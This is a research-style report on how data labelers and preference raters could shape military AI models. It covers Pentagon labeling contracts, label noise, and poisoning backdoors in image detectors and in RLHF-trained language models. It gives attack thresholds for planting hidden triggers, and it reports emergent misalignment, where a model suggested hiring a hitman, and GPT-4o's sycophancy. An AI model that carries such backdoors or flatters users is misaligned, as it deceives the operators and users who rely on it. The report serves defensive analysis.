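Scale AI, the labeling company that worked on Maven, has the best-documented contracts for data made directly for the US military. In September 2025, it reached a five-year agreement with CDAO worth up to $100 million. Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* reported that the first project was a $40.7 million commitment for "AI-ready data", about two-fifths of the maximum.

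The $500 million deal of May 2026 expanded this agreement. Dan Tadross, who leads Scale's public-sector business, told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the original. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) reports that any part of the department can now order any Scale product without a new competition. Components of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps have already placed orders. Here too, the $500 million is a ceiling.

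"AI-ready data" is vague and may not include any text for training language models. Harris, Scale's head of defense, uses the term for labeled data from the company's center in St. Louis, where annotators mark up optical, infrared and radar images. The term could also cover sorting the department's documents so that a model can search them. Neither Axios nor Harris reports that any of the $40.7 million paid for example answers or rankings.

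A separate Army contract is better evidence. In August 2025, the Army awarded Scale $99 million for research and development, and the company's announcement lists "generative AI dataset creation" alongside image labeling. That probably includes instruction data or preference data, though Scale AI (2025) doesn't describe the datasets. It also doesn't specify how many people make them or whether those people are employees, subcontractors or freelancers.

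Officials have their best chance of seeing the labels under contracts like these, because the government is paying for the data itself. An officer could read some of the answers and reject a bad batch, but it is not publicly known whether anyone does. Even a careful reader would learn little about who wrote an answer, or what that person was instructed to prefer, unless the contract also required Scale to hand over records of the writers and the labeling instructions.

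### Training on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified material. Models on classified networks could already read such material to answer questions, but they did not learn from it. The training would take place in accredited data centers, using a copy of a company's model, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The Pentagon would first test how well models do with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite imagery.

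The government would keep ownership of the data. Company employees would see it only rarely, and only with a security clearance, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. This would reverse the usual arrangement, in which the developer's side sees the training data and officials generally don't.

A model can learn facts from raw surveillance reports without labelers, but teaching it to answer an analyst's questions about them takes people who have read the reports. Ordinary commercial raters couldn't do this, so the work would probably fall to military analysts or cleared contractors. The published accounts of the plan mention neither group. The copy would also start with the dispositions civilian raters had given it, and further training might change only some of them.

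According to Engadget, Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that people could receive information above their clearance if the whole department used one such model. Labelers could make this more or less likely, because their example answers teach the model how much detail to give.

It isn't clear whether training on classified data has begun. By May 2026, Scale was advertising a platform on which government staff could fine-tune language models on classified networks, so at least some of the tools exist. But the August and September reports on ChatGPT Mil, Grok and the move away from Claude don't mention any model trained on classified data.

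## How far can labels change what an image model detects?

Labelers' influence is easier to measure in image models than in language models, because a photograph usually has a correct label. Researchers can corrupt a known share of the labels, train a model on them and count the extra mistakes it makes. In these experiments, image models tolerate a surprising amount of scattered error, but they learn to repeat consistent errors.

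### How a detector learns from boxes

An object detector has to find objects and name them. During training, a typical detector proposes many boxes for each image and gives every box a score for each class on the list. The training software measures how much these proposals overlap with the labelers' boxes, dividing the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover together. The result is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch.

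If a proposal overlaps a labeler's box enough, often by at least 0.5, the software adjusts the model to raise its score for the labeled class and move the proposal closer to the box. It treats the other proposals as background and lowers their scores.

A bad label can disrupt this in three ways:

- If a labeler draws a good box around a pickup but chooses "military truck", the model learns to find the pickup and give it the wrong name.
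- If a labeler leaves the pickup out, the software treats it as background. When the model correctly proposes a box there, the software corrects it as though it had made a mistake.
- If a labeler misplaces the box, the model learns to include some road and leave out part of the truck. A proposal that fits the truck well may not overlap the label enough, in which case the software treats it as background too.

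Misplaced boxes matter most for small objects. Suppose a labeler draws a box of the right size, but three pixels too far right and three too low. For an object 100 pixels across, the overlap with the correct box is 0.89. For one 12 pixels across, it is only 0.39, which is too low to count as a match.

Tiny objects are common in aerial images. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise*, used 28,036 aerial images in which the average object is 12.7 pixels across. They corrupted labels at random and measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. Removing 60 percent of the boxes that mark objects lowered the score by less than 2 points, though the detector scored only about 16 with clean labels. Large errors in the boxes' positions and sizes did much more harm. On a more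 lenient version of the measure, one detector scored 45.0 with clean labels, 44.0 with errors of up to 10 percent, and 15.4 with errors of up to 40 percent.

*FMG-Det* (Hannan, Doster and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in ordinary photographs. A standard detector's score fell from 77.3 to 71.9 when the researchers shifted the boxes slightly, and to 44.3 when they doubled the size of the shifts. Using software to redraw the boxes before training, along with a modified detector, brought the score back up to 69.3.

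Wrong classes lowered average precision less than misplaced boxes did. When Zhu's team gave 40 percent of the objects a random wrong class, the detector that had done so badly with misplaced boxes fell only from 17.0 to 14.1 on the stricter scale. But average precision is a poor guide to military harm. An analyst can still tell that a truck is there when its box is slightly off, but a "military" label on a farmer's pickup gives the analyst false information about what it is.

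Honest labelers seem to choose the wrong class less often than they miss objects or misplace boxes. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had people relabel four standard sets of street scenes and everyday photographs, with at least 11 people judging each object's class. In one set, COCO, missing objects amounted to 44.1 percent of the original number of boxes, misplaced boxes to 21.0 percent and wrong classes to 0.7 percent. Many of the missing objects were small. For larger objects whose class people largely agreed on, the figures were 7.3, 9.5 and 0.3 percent. *NBBOX* (2024), which covers aerial and satellite images, also treats imprecise boxes as more common in practice than wrong classes.

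A cluster of wrong class labels in a dataset of cars and people would therefore deserve an explanation. A similar cluster in military data would be weaker evidence of sabotage, because a military truck and a civilian one can look almost identical from above.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Random errors are spread across the wrong classes. Suppose labelers give 1,000 of 20,000 pickup trucks a random wrong class from a list of 38, the number on Project Maven's first list. Each of the 37 wrong classes then gets about 27 trucks, while 19,000 trucks have the correct label, so no single mistake is common enough for the model to learn.

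The classic demonstration is *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), which added randomly labeled images to a fixed set of correctly labeled ones. A model still read handwritten digits with more than 90 percent accuracy when there were 100 random labels for every reliable one. Only about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 from pure guessing. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, accuracy was still 85 percent with ten random labels per reliable one.

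This tolerance depends on having enough correct examples, and the number needed grows with the noise. To reach 90 percent accuracy on digits, a model needed 2,000 correct examples when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. The correct label must also remain the most common one. When Rolnick's team steered the errors toward particular wrong classes, performance held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. The team also assumed that nobody was choosing the errors on purpose. In their tests, the chance of an error could depend on the object's class but not on the particular image.

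*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that real labeling errors are more likely on difficult, ambiguous or degraded images. Nassar, Pavon-Harr and colleagues saw this in *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations With Krippendorff's Alpha* (2019), where low resolution in drone and surveillance footage sometimes made it hard for labelers to tell people from bicycles. According to *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026), visually plausible wrong labels like these are also a tougher test for a model than arbitrary ones.

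A systematic error recurs under the same conditions, and the training software can't distinguish it from a real rule about the world. Such errors can occur without anyone being at fault. *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection* (2025) deals with drones that carry both a color and a thermal camera. Boxes that fit one camera's picture are off target in the other's, so all the labels for the second camera are wrong, and collecting more of them wouldn't help. If a manager defines a class incorrectly, the effect is similar.

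Hannan's team argued that their random shifts were harder on a model than most real conditions, because a model can learn consistent human errors more easily. Learning those errors helps a model score well on data that contains them, but it is a security problem because the model will also repeat them.

### One thousand pickups

Suppose a training set contains 20,000 images of civilian pickups, one in each image, and one labeler marks 1,000 of them as military vehicles. If the wrong labels are scattered, nothing in the images tells the model which pickups will have them. Training penalizes the model for giving a low score to whatever label it finds. If *q* is the model's "military" score for pickups, the average penalty is

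−0.05 ln *q* − 0.95 ln(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *q* is 0.05. A well-calibrated model, meaning one whose scores match the actual frequencies, would therefore give pickups a "military" score of about 0.05. If the system raises an alarm at 0.5, the labeler has achieved almost nothing.

Now suppose all 1,000 wrong labels are on images from one valley, which supplies 1,250 of the 20,000. If the model can recognize the valley, perhaps from the color of the soil or the shape of the fields, it will give scores of about 0.8 there (1,000 divided by 1,250) and close to zero elsewhere, because this fits the labels better than a single score. Ordinary pickups in the valley now set off the alarm, although the number of wrong labels hasn't changed and the average score across all 20,000 images is still 0.05.

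**The concentration of wrong labels matters more than their number.** Rolnick's condition still holds for the dataset as a whole, where 95 percent of the pickup labels are correct, but it fails in the valley.

Real models may confuse the valley with similar terrain, and their scores are often poorly calibrated, but they can use the background as a clue. *Manual Data Labeling for Vision-Based Machine Learning and AI*, from Airbus's innovation center Acubed, warns against datasets in which every dog has a green background and every cat has a white one.

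How a manager assigns the work therefore affects security, even if the manager chooses the method for convenience. If each labeler gets a region, one person may decide nearly every label in the valley. xView divided its work by square and category, which gave its labelers the same kind of local control. If software assigns the valley's images at random to 20 people, each gets about 62, and a hostile labeler who marks all of them as military moves the score there only to about 0.05.

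Random assignment also helps with carelessness. Acubed found that a labeler's last few batches generally contain many more errors than the first ones. If the batches follow a drone's flight path, a tired labeler's mistakes will fall mostly on one place.

Labelers who stay with one region learn what the local vehicles look like and probably make fewer honest mistakes, and random assignment loses that advantage. It also doesn't protect against a quality lead who can change labels in any region.

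### Mislabeling on purpose

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that changing training labels alone can give an image model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular cue is present. Researchers had generally believed that an attacker also had to change the images, which would have made a developer who controlled the images fairly safe. Changing 1,000 labels, or 2 percent of CIFAR-10's training set, made the hidden behavior appear in 99.4 percent of test images with the cue. Accuracy on normal images fell by only 1.8 points, a drop that a developer could easily put down to chance.

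That was one of their strongest results. The same number of changed labels produced the behavior 48 percent of the time in another type of model, and 21 percent of the time with a different cue. When the developer adapted a large model already trained on other images, which is closer to current practice, 1,500 changed labels produced the behavior about 40 percent of the time.

The attack was also weaker when the attacker knew less of the training data, so a quality lead with access to the whole dataset could carry it out much more effectively than a crowd worker.

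*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) tested a case closer to military use. The researchers, at the Dutch research organization TNO, collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They corrupted between 20 and 40 percent of the training images, altering both the pictures and the labels so that the model would report "military truck" when a cue was present. The attack succeeded at most 10 percent of the time when 20 percent of the images were corrupted, but 35 to 52 percent of the time, depending on the model and the cue's size, when 40 percent were.

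The wrong labels seem to have caused most of the errors. In many cases, the models called objects military trucks just as frequently in images without the cue, so the attack was more like the scattered pickups, in much greater numbers, than a true backdoor. It was also conspicuous, because one detector's overall score on clean images fell from about 95 to between 65 and 77 at the highest level of corruption. Liezenga's team concluded that people could catch such an attack by inspecting the data or testing the model on correctly labeled images.

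### Wrong answers in the test set

Developers test a finished model on labeled images that they kept out of training. If those labels are wrong in the same way as the training labels, the test results won't show the damage.

Suppose the test set contains 2,000 civilian pickups, 125 of them from the valley, and the same labeler has marked 100 of those 125 as military. A model trained on correct labels classifies all 2,000 as civilian, while one trained on the corrupted labels classifies the 125 from the valley as military and the rest as civilian.

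| Model | Actual error rate on pickups | Error rate the developer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct labels | 0% | 5% |
| Trained on corrupted labels | 6.25% | 1.25% |

The developer would conclude that the corrupted model was better than the sound one and might well deploy it. Bad test labels can also lead the developer to repeat this mistake with the next version, whereas bad training labels damage one model. Nassar and colleagues made the related point in 2019 that noisy labels matter less in training than in rigorous evaluation.

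*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) found something similar in practice, without any sabotage. Software flagged suspicious labels in ten standard sets of images, text and audio, and five crowd workers checked each flagged item selected for review. On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. For ImageNet, a widely used set of photographs, the figure was about 6 percent, and a later expert review suggested it was closer to 20 percent.

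Correcting the label errors barely changed how 34 models ranked on ImageNet as a whole, but it nearly reversed their order on the mislabeled images alone. On those images, the model ranked first by the original labels fell to 29th by the corrected ones, and the last-ranked model rose to first. The larger models had apparently learned the labelers' habits as well as how to recognize the objects. Northcutt's team recommends paying for high-quality test labels even if the budget allows only cheaper labels for training.

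In Penquitt's 2026 results, one detector trained on the original labels of KITTI, a set of street scenes, scored 78.5 when tested against those labels and 27.3 against more complete new ones. Another model, which had not been tuned to KITTI, scored 29.2 against the original labels and 39.4 against the new ones, overtaking the first. Part of the difference reflects areas that KITTI's creators deliberately ignored, so not all of it is error. Even so, a buyer who wanted every vehicle found would have chosen the wrong model by relying on the original labels.

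An agency could reduce this risk by having its own analysts label the test images and keeping those images away from the contractor. The test would also need enough images from each important area, because even perfect labels can't reveal a problem in a valley that the test leaves out. The agency would need separate results for each area.

### How well the results carry over

None of these experiments used operational military imagery. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels square and shows a single object, so changing 2 percent of Maven's labels may not have the effect that Jha's team measured. The difference between random and systematic error is more likely to apply to military models, because it follows from how training works.

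Military detectors may be less vulnerable than the academic ones. At 30 percent corruption, the attack that Liezenga's team adapted had succeeded 48.5 and 75.7 percent of the time on two civilian datasets in earlier research. On the military vehicles, the adapted attack succeeded at most 28.9 percent of the time against the same type of model. But the team's military dataset was small, came from public sources and consisted mostly of large objects seen from the ground. They caution that firm conclusions need larger and more representative military data.

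Other differences could make military detectors more vulnerable. Hannan and colleagues found that misplaced boxes did more harm when there were few training examples, and some military objects are rare. Wrong classes may also do more harm to the detection of rare objects. In the aerial images, one of the detectors that Zhu's team tested scored 24.5 on vehicles with clean labels and 24.2 when 40 percent of the classes were wrong. On swimming pools, a much rarer class, its score fell from 4.7 to zero, though 4.7 was already poor and another detector was less affected.

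Most of the research also uses errors that software generates. Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026), in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, mislabeled 10 to 70 percent of two remote-sensing datasets and found that automated filtering helped. Penquitt and colleagues found that methods that worked well on artificial errors performed poorly on real ones. A careful insider's wrong labels would differ from both kinds of error because they would be far fewer, all plausible and all in one area. NGA could measure that risk by changing the labels for one area in a copy of its training data, retraining a detector and comparing its false alarms there with those elsewhere.

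## How far can raters change how a language model behaves?

A photograph usually has a correct label, but the "correct" choice between two chatbot answers is mostly whatever raters prefer. A few raters therefore can't normally overturn a preference that nearly all the others share, though they can decide the outcome when the others are split. People who write example answers probably have more influence than people who rank answers.

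### From choices to scores

A reward model's score for an answer means something only in comparison with its score for another answer to the same request. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, give the standard formula. If *d* is answer A's score minus answer B's, the chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)),

which is the logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent.

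For each comparison, the training software penalizes the reward model more when the model gave the rater's choice a lower probability. If a share *p* of raters choose A, the average penalty is smallest when the predicted chance of A equals *p*. The gap between the scores is then ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose an officer asks which house to strike, and 90 percent of raters favor the cautious answer. The log-odds gap is ln 9, or about 2.20. If careless raters flip a random 10 percent of all the labels, the cautious answer keeps 81 of its 90 points and gains 1 of the other 10. It then has 82 percent and a gap of about 1.52, so the preference is weaker but still favors caution. Random flips can't reverse a majority unless they affect more than half the labels. Hostile raters would have to move more than 40 percentage points of the vote to reverse this one.

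Raters disagree more about other requests. Suppose a commander tells the model to leave caveats about a source out of a report, and raters split 55 to 45 in favor of including them anyway. The reward gap is only 0.20. If six raters in every hundred switch sides, the split becomes 49 to 51, the gap becomes −0.04, and the reward model scores the report without the caveats higher.

The same six votes would change the gap more in the strike example, from 2.20 to 1.66, but the cautious answer would still win easily. **Raters have more power to reverse a preference when judgment is contested than when nearly everyone agrees.** People are likely to disagree about when to refuse an order and when to report a doubt.

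How much a gap of 0.04 matters depends on the next stage, in which training rewards the assistant for high scores but penalizes it for moving away from its earlier behavior. The developer sets the strength of that penalty, usually written β. If only two answers are possible, the ideal result of training multiplies the assistant's starting odds of giving A rather than B by exp(*d*/β). With β at 1, an assistant that starts at even odds would mention its doubts 55 percent of the time before the six raters switch and 49 percent afterward. With β at 0.1, the figures are 88 and 40 percent. A developer who sets a weak penalty can therefore turn a narrow majority among raters into a strong disposition in the assistant.

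Raters don't usually vote on the same request. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) reports that in a widely used Anthropic dataset, one person wrote each request and chose between the two answers. The reward model therefore infers the majority view from similar requests. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 comparisons concern reporting doubts to a superior, and that they split 110 to 90. Changing 12 of those labels, or 0.012 percent of the dataset, would reverse the majority. This is a worst case, because thousands of other comparisons that reward honesty would probably influence the scores on this topic too.

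### Corrupting the reward model is the easy part

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human choices to train a reward model, then uses the reward model to train the assistant. Rando and Tramèr simulated a rater who tried to plant a backdoor through this process, so that the assistant would help with harmful requests only when a cue was present. They used roughly 42,500 comparisons and LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

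Corrupting 212 of the comparisons, or 0.5 percent, was enough to compromise the reward model. With the cue present, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher only 42.5 percent of the time, down from 73.3 percent. Without the cue, it was as accurate as before, so a developer's normal tests would have shown nothing wrong.

The assistant itself was much harder to corrupt. With two exceptions, the backdoor survived the full training only when about 5 percent of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were bad. It survived at 3 percent if the developer ran the final stage twice, though it was less effective, or if the bad labels all concerned a single topic, though it then hardly spread to other topics. In the final stage the assistant writes its own answers, which the attacker can't choose or label. Rando and Tramèr called RLHF "surprisingly robust" and suggested that it tolerates bad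 labels partly because honest raters disagree so often.

A rater who made 50 comparisons a day would produce 212 in about four days and 2,100 in about two months, so one person could plausibly corrupt a dataset of this size. If the 5 percent threshold also holds for a million comparisons, an attacker would need 50,000 bad comparisons, or about four years of one person's work.

The experiment favored the attacker in other ways. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the same requests in both stages. The attacker also wrote the requests and put the cue in them, which a rater who only compares answers to other people's requests can't do. Having different people write the requests and rank the answers would therefore be a simple defense, and Rando and Tramèr mention it as a way to make the process more robust.

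### Length, punctuation and brand names

Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who could only flip labels. The attacker tried to make LLaMA-7B write longer answers by flipping labels in a dataset where raters had judged which answer was less harmful. With 5 percent of the labels flipped, the model wrote a longer answer than a model trained on the original labels on 73.1 percent of test requests, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In a similar test, the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers rose from 1.7 to 76.3 percent.

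These effects are large for 5 percent. The formula suggests this is because raters judging harm care little about length or punctuation, so there is no strong majority to overcome. The clean reward model scored the longer of two answers higher 41.5 percent of the time and the corrupted one 50.2 percent, a small change that still visibly altered what the assistant wrote.

How the attacker chose the flips also mattered. Less selective flips made answers longer on only 57.1 percent of requests. They also raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4 to 13.7 percent, which a developer might notice, while careful flips raised it to 9.9 percent. But choosing carefully required access to the entire dataset, which a quality lead might have and a freelance rater would not. When the team discarded the 5 percent of examples that fit the reward model worst, the attack became somewhat weaker, but the share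 of harmful answers rose to 12.0 percent.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make an assistant with 11 billion parameters praise or criticize particular companies and groups, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. They added corrupted comparisons equal to about 1 percent of one dataset and 4.6 percent of another. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of name, sentiment and dataset. Praise was easier to produce than criticism, and in the most extreme cases the assistant praised its target in at least 95 percent of its answers. Any user would notice that much praise, but might miss a subtler attack, such as favoring one supplier only in answers about procurement. The team didn't test a subtler attack.

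This attacker both wrote and ranked answers, corrupting both the instruction data and the reward model's data. When the team used a clean reward model to choose among the corrupted assistant's answers, the reward model rarely chose the planted ones until they had become the majority. The researchers therefore recommend getting the two kinds of data from different sources. A military customer with a choice of vendors could ask one to write the examples and another to supply the rankings.

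### A backdoor that doesn't need an exact phrase

*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor triggered by a broad style of request instead of a fixed phrase. The researchers corrupted 1 or 10 percent of the preference data for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With 1 percent corrupted, the largest model gave harmful answers to 71.7 percent of requests in the targeted style, including wordings that were not in its training data. With 10 percent corrupted, it did so for 85.6 percent. Six existing defenses helped only a little, and the best of them reduced the success rate from 75.8 to 53.2 percent on a smaller model with 10 percent corruption.

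However, the largest model also gave harmful answers to 24 to 28 percent of normal inputs, so its safety training was weak to begin with. Raters might find a commercial assistant's behavior harder to change.

Most of these tests used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common way to train against a reward model, was slightly more resistant. For one small model, the success rate at 1 percent corruption was 57.3 percent with PPO and 61.7 percent with DPO.

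Dutta and colleagues also tried a version of Rando and Tramèr's attack with PPO, and it worked 62.5 percent of the time with only 1 percent of the data corrupted. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier 5 percent threshold. Dutta's team targeted only violent requests and measured harm differently, which may explain some of the difference. Until someone repeats both experiments under the same conditions, 5 percent is not a safe limit to rely on.

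### Does a bigger dataset dilute the damage?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that one type of backdoor took about as many corrupted documents to plant in a model trained on a large dataset as in one trained on a small dataset. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 corrupted documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish when a cue was present, even though the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text. With 100 documents the attack failed.

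This was pretraining text, which a model learns from before labelers are involved, so the finding applies to labelers only by analogy. The same team's experiments with instruction data are more relevant, and the researchers note that developers often get such data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a cue was present. Again, the number of bad examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

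The extra clean data in that test consisted of harmless, unrelated tasks. The number of correct refusals always equaled the number of bad examples, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the data contained a few hundred bad examples and thousands of additional refusals.

For labelers, that difference probably means that dilution protects much better against an open change in disposition than against a backdoor. If a writer adds 250 examples of a model obeying unlawful orders to a dataset with 10,000 refusals of similar orders, the refusals contradict them directly and should outweigh them. But if the 250 examples all contain a cue that appears nowhere else in the dataset, nothing contradicts them.

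Continued training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that it did so slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had introduced the backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive the instruction and preference training that a commercial model goes through, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

### Writers may matter more than raters

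In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied which stage of training gives a model its values. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and repeatedly asked them 550 questions about subjects such as abortion and immigration. Instruction data changed the models' positions quickly. One dataset, taken from real conversations with a chatbot, made a model 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral position on immigration, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Neither dataset tested was designed to teach political views.

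Training on two standard sets of preference data then changed the models much less. The preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in length, tone or style and expressed similar values, so the models learned little about values from them. The researchers call the effect minimal, which seems slightly too strong, since one algorithm made a model 27 points more likely to take a supportive position on climate change.

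The team then built pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides. PPO still barely changed the model's position on immigration. DPO strengthened the preferred position if the model already leaned that way, and otherwise moved the model only part of the way towards it. Two raters who make identical choices could therefore have quite different effects depending on the training algorithm, which neither of them knows.

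These were small models, but there is similar evidence for large ones. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, and trained them on Gemini's instruction data using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. The resulting models closely matched the released ones on safety tests, including how often they gave unsafe answers and how often they refused harmless requests that looked harmful. The researchers don't claim that this holds for other companies' models, and say it could change in future versions of Gemini.

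Gemini is one of the models on GenAI.mil. If the military version gets its dispositions in the same way, whoever writes the example answers has more influence over what it refuses than whoever ranks answers later. Some of those writers may be other models, which can pass on traits through data that looks harmless. A bad writer's work may also be hard to undo. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing examples with an undesirable trait from the instruction data often works surprisingly poorly.

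### Narrow examples, broad misbehavior

Bad training examples can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave answers that the researchers judged to be misaligned to 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. Its answers included a suggestion to hire a hitman to deal with a husband and a claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers to these questions.

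Models trained on the same insecure code did not develop the problem if the users in the examples had explicitly asked for flaws, for instance to teach a class, so the code alone did not cause it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the problem depends on the intent the examples imply. Later studies that they review produced similar results with bad medical, financial and legal advice.

A test of refusals could easily miss this. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, while giving bad advice in response to innocent ones. An agency that checked only whether its model refused unlawful orders might conclude that nothing had changed.

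The 20 percent figure is a poor guide to what a few dishonest raters could do, because all 6,000 answers were bad and no later training corrected the result. A single labeler at a large vendor would control only a tiny part of the data. The experiment is closer to the case of a contractor who supplies an entire small dataset for one military task, and whose writers all make the same mistake or follow the same bad instruction.

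Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model, so the usual objection that the test models were too small is less convincing here. The problem was almost absent in weaker models, and it was more common in GPT-4.1, at about 50 percent, than in GPT-4o. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between the two model sizes they tested, and Souly's team needed about the same number of documents for every size they tested. These results don't prove that today's largest models are equally easy to corrupt.

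### When users prefer agreement

Ordinary users contributed to a change of this kind in April 2025 without meaning any harm. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and the company believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

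The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway. It completed the release on April 25 and began reversing it three days later.

The episode shows that honest ratings can push a model in a direction its developer doesn't want, and that the weight the developer gives those ratings can matter more than any individual rating. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not estimate how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, so we can't tell from this episode how many ratings it takes to change a model.

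Officers may well prefer a model that endorses their plans. When Emil Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better, he was citing user preference, the same kind of evidence that misled OpenAI, though nothing suggests that those versions were sycophantic. Heavy public use exposed ChatGPT's sycophancy within days. A model on a classified network has far fewer users, and they can't post its strange answers online.

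### Can training correct for bad labels?

Developers can design training to account for labeling errors. If they know that a random 10 percent of labels are flipped, they can recover the original 90 percent majority from the 82 percent they observe: (0.82 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.90. With enough data, random carelessness is therefore fairly manageable.

Deliberate flips are harder to deal with. Suppose the developer sees the 49 to 51 split and knows only that someone may have shifted it by up to six points in either direction. The original share could be anywhere from 43 to 55 percent, so the developer can't calculate which answer most raters preferred. It would have to collect more judgments from people it trusts or decide the question itself.

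Recent research has similar limits. *RoDiF* (2026), which studies robots rather than language models, offers a method that can tolerate corrupted preferences, but the developer must first estimate the largest share that could be corrupted. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) cites earlier proofs that, in related problems, the best possible guarantee gets worse in proportion to the corrupted share. If 12 labels in 100,000 were bad, a guarantee for the model as a whole would hardly change, even if those 12 determined whether the model reports doubts.

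Until recently, most work on fixed preference datasets dealt with random noise. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) identifies deliberate attacks as a gap in this research and proposes training methods designed for a limited number of flipped labels. It also cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons may need a large number of them.

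*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that preference labels affect a model less directly and less predictably than numerical rewards do. A rater planning an attack normally can't retrain the model to test the plan, and won't know what other raters chose or which algorithm the developer uses.

### Which dispositions could a few raters move?

Raters can most easily change a model's behavior where honest raters disagree and few comparisons exist. For a military model, this probably includes whether it questions an order of doubtful legality, how strongly it objects to a commander's plan, and whether it mentions a doubt that nobody asked about. Raters can also easily change traits that other raters hardly notice, such as how confident an answer sounds or which supplier it mentions first. A few people could plausibly shift any of these if they rated much of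 the relevant material.

A military project is more likely than a civilian one to give a single rater enough of the data to plant a backdoor. If a developer hired 20 cleared raters to produce 5,000 comparisons to train a model to refuse less, each would contribute 250, or 5 percent. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor survived the full training at that share, although the threshold might be quite different for a model that had already had extensive civilian training.

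A few raters could probably not make a model openly willing to help with a massacre, or make it lie routinely about plain facts. Nearly all other raters would prefer the opposite behavior, the instruction data would also train the model against it, and testing would easily reveal the change. A few raters also couldn't do much to change a model's knowledge, most of which comes from pretraining. A backdoor is the exception, because it can reverse even a unanimous preference in the rare cases where its cue is present. But to plant one, a rater would usually need to write the requests as well as rank the answers.

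## How much is decided by whoever writes the labeling instructions?

Suppose a team has to separate civilian pickups from military ones, and its instructions say "a pickup carrying people in the back is a military vehicle". The author may have a good reason for the rule, because fighters in the area often travel that way, but farm workers do too. Labelers who follow the rule will mark every pickup carrying farm workers in the back as military, and image models readily learn such consistent errors.

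The argument that instruction authors matter more than labelers goes as follows:

1. Companies pay labelers to follow the instructions.
2. Quality checks measure how well the labels agree with the instructions.
3. An error or bias in the instructions therefore reaches every item it applies to and passes every check.

The premises are roughly right, but both have exceptions, so the conclusion is a little too strong.

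### How closely labelers follow instructions

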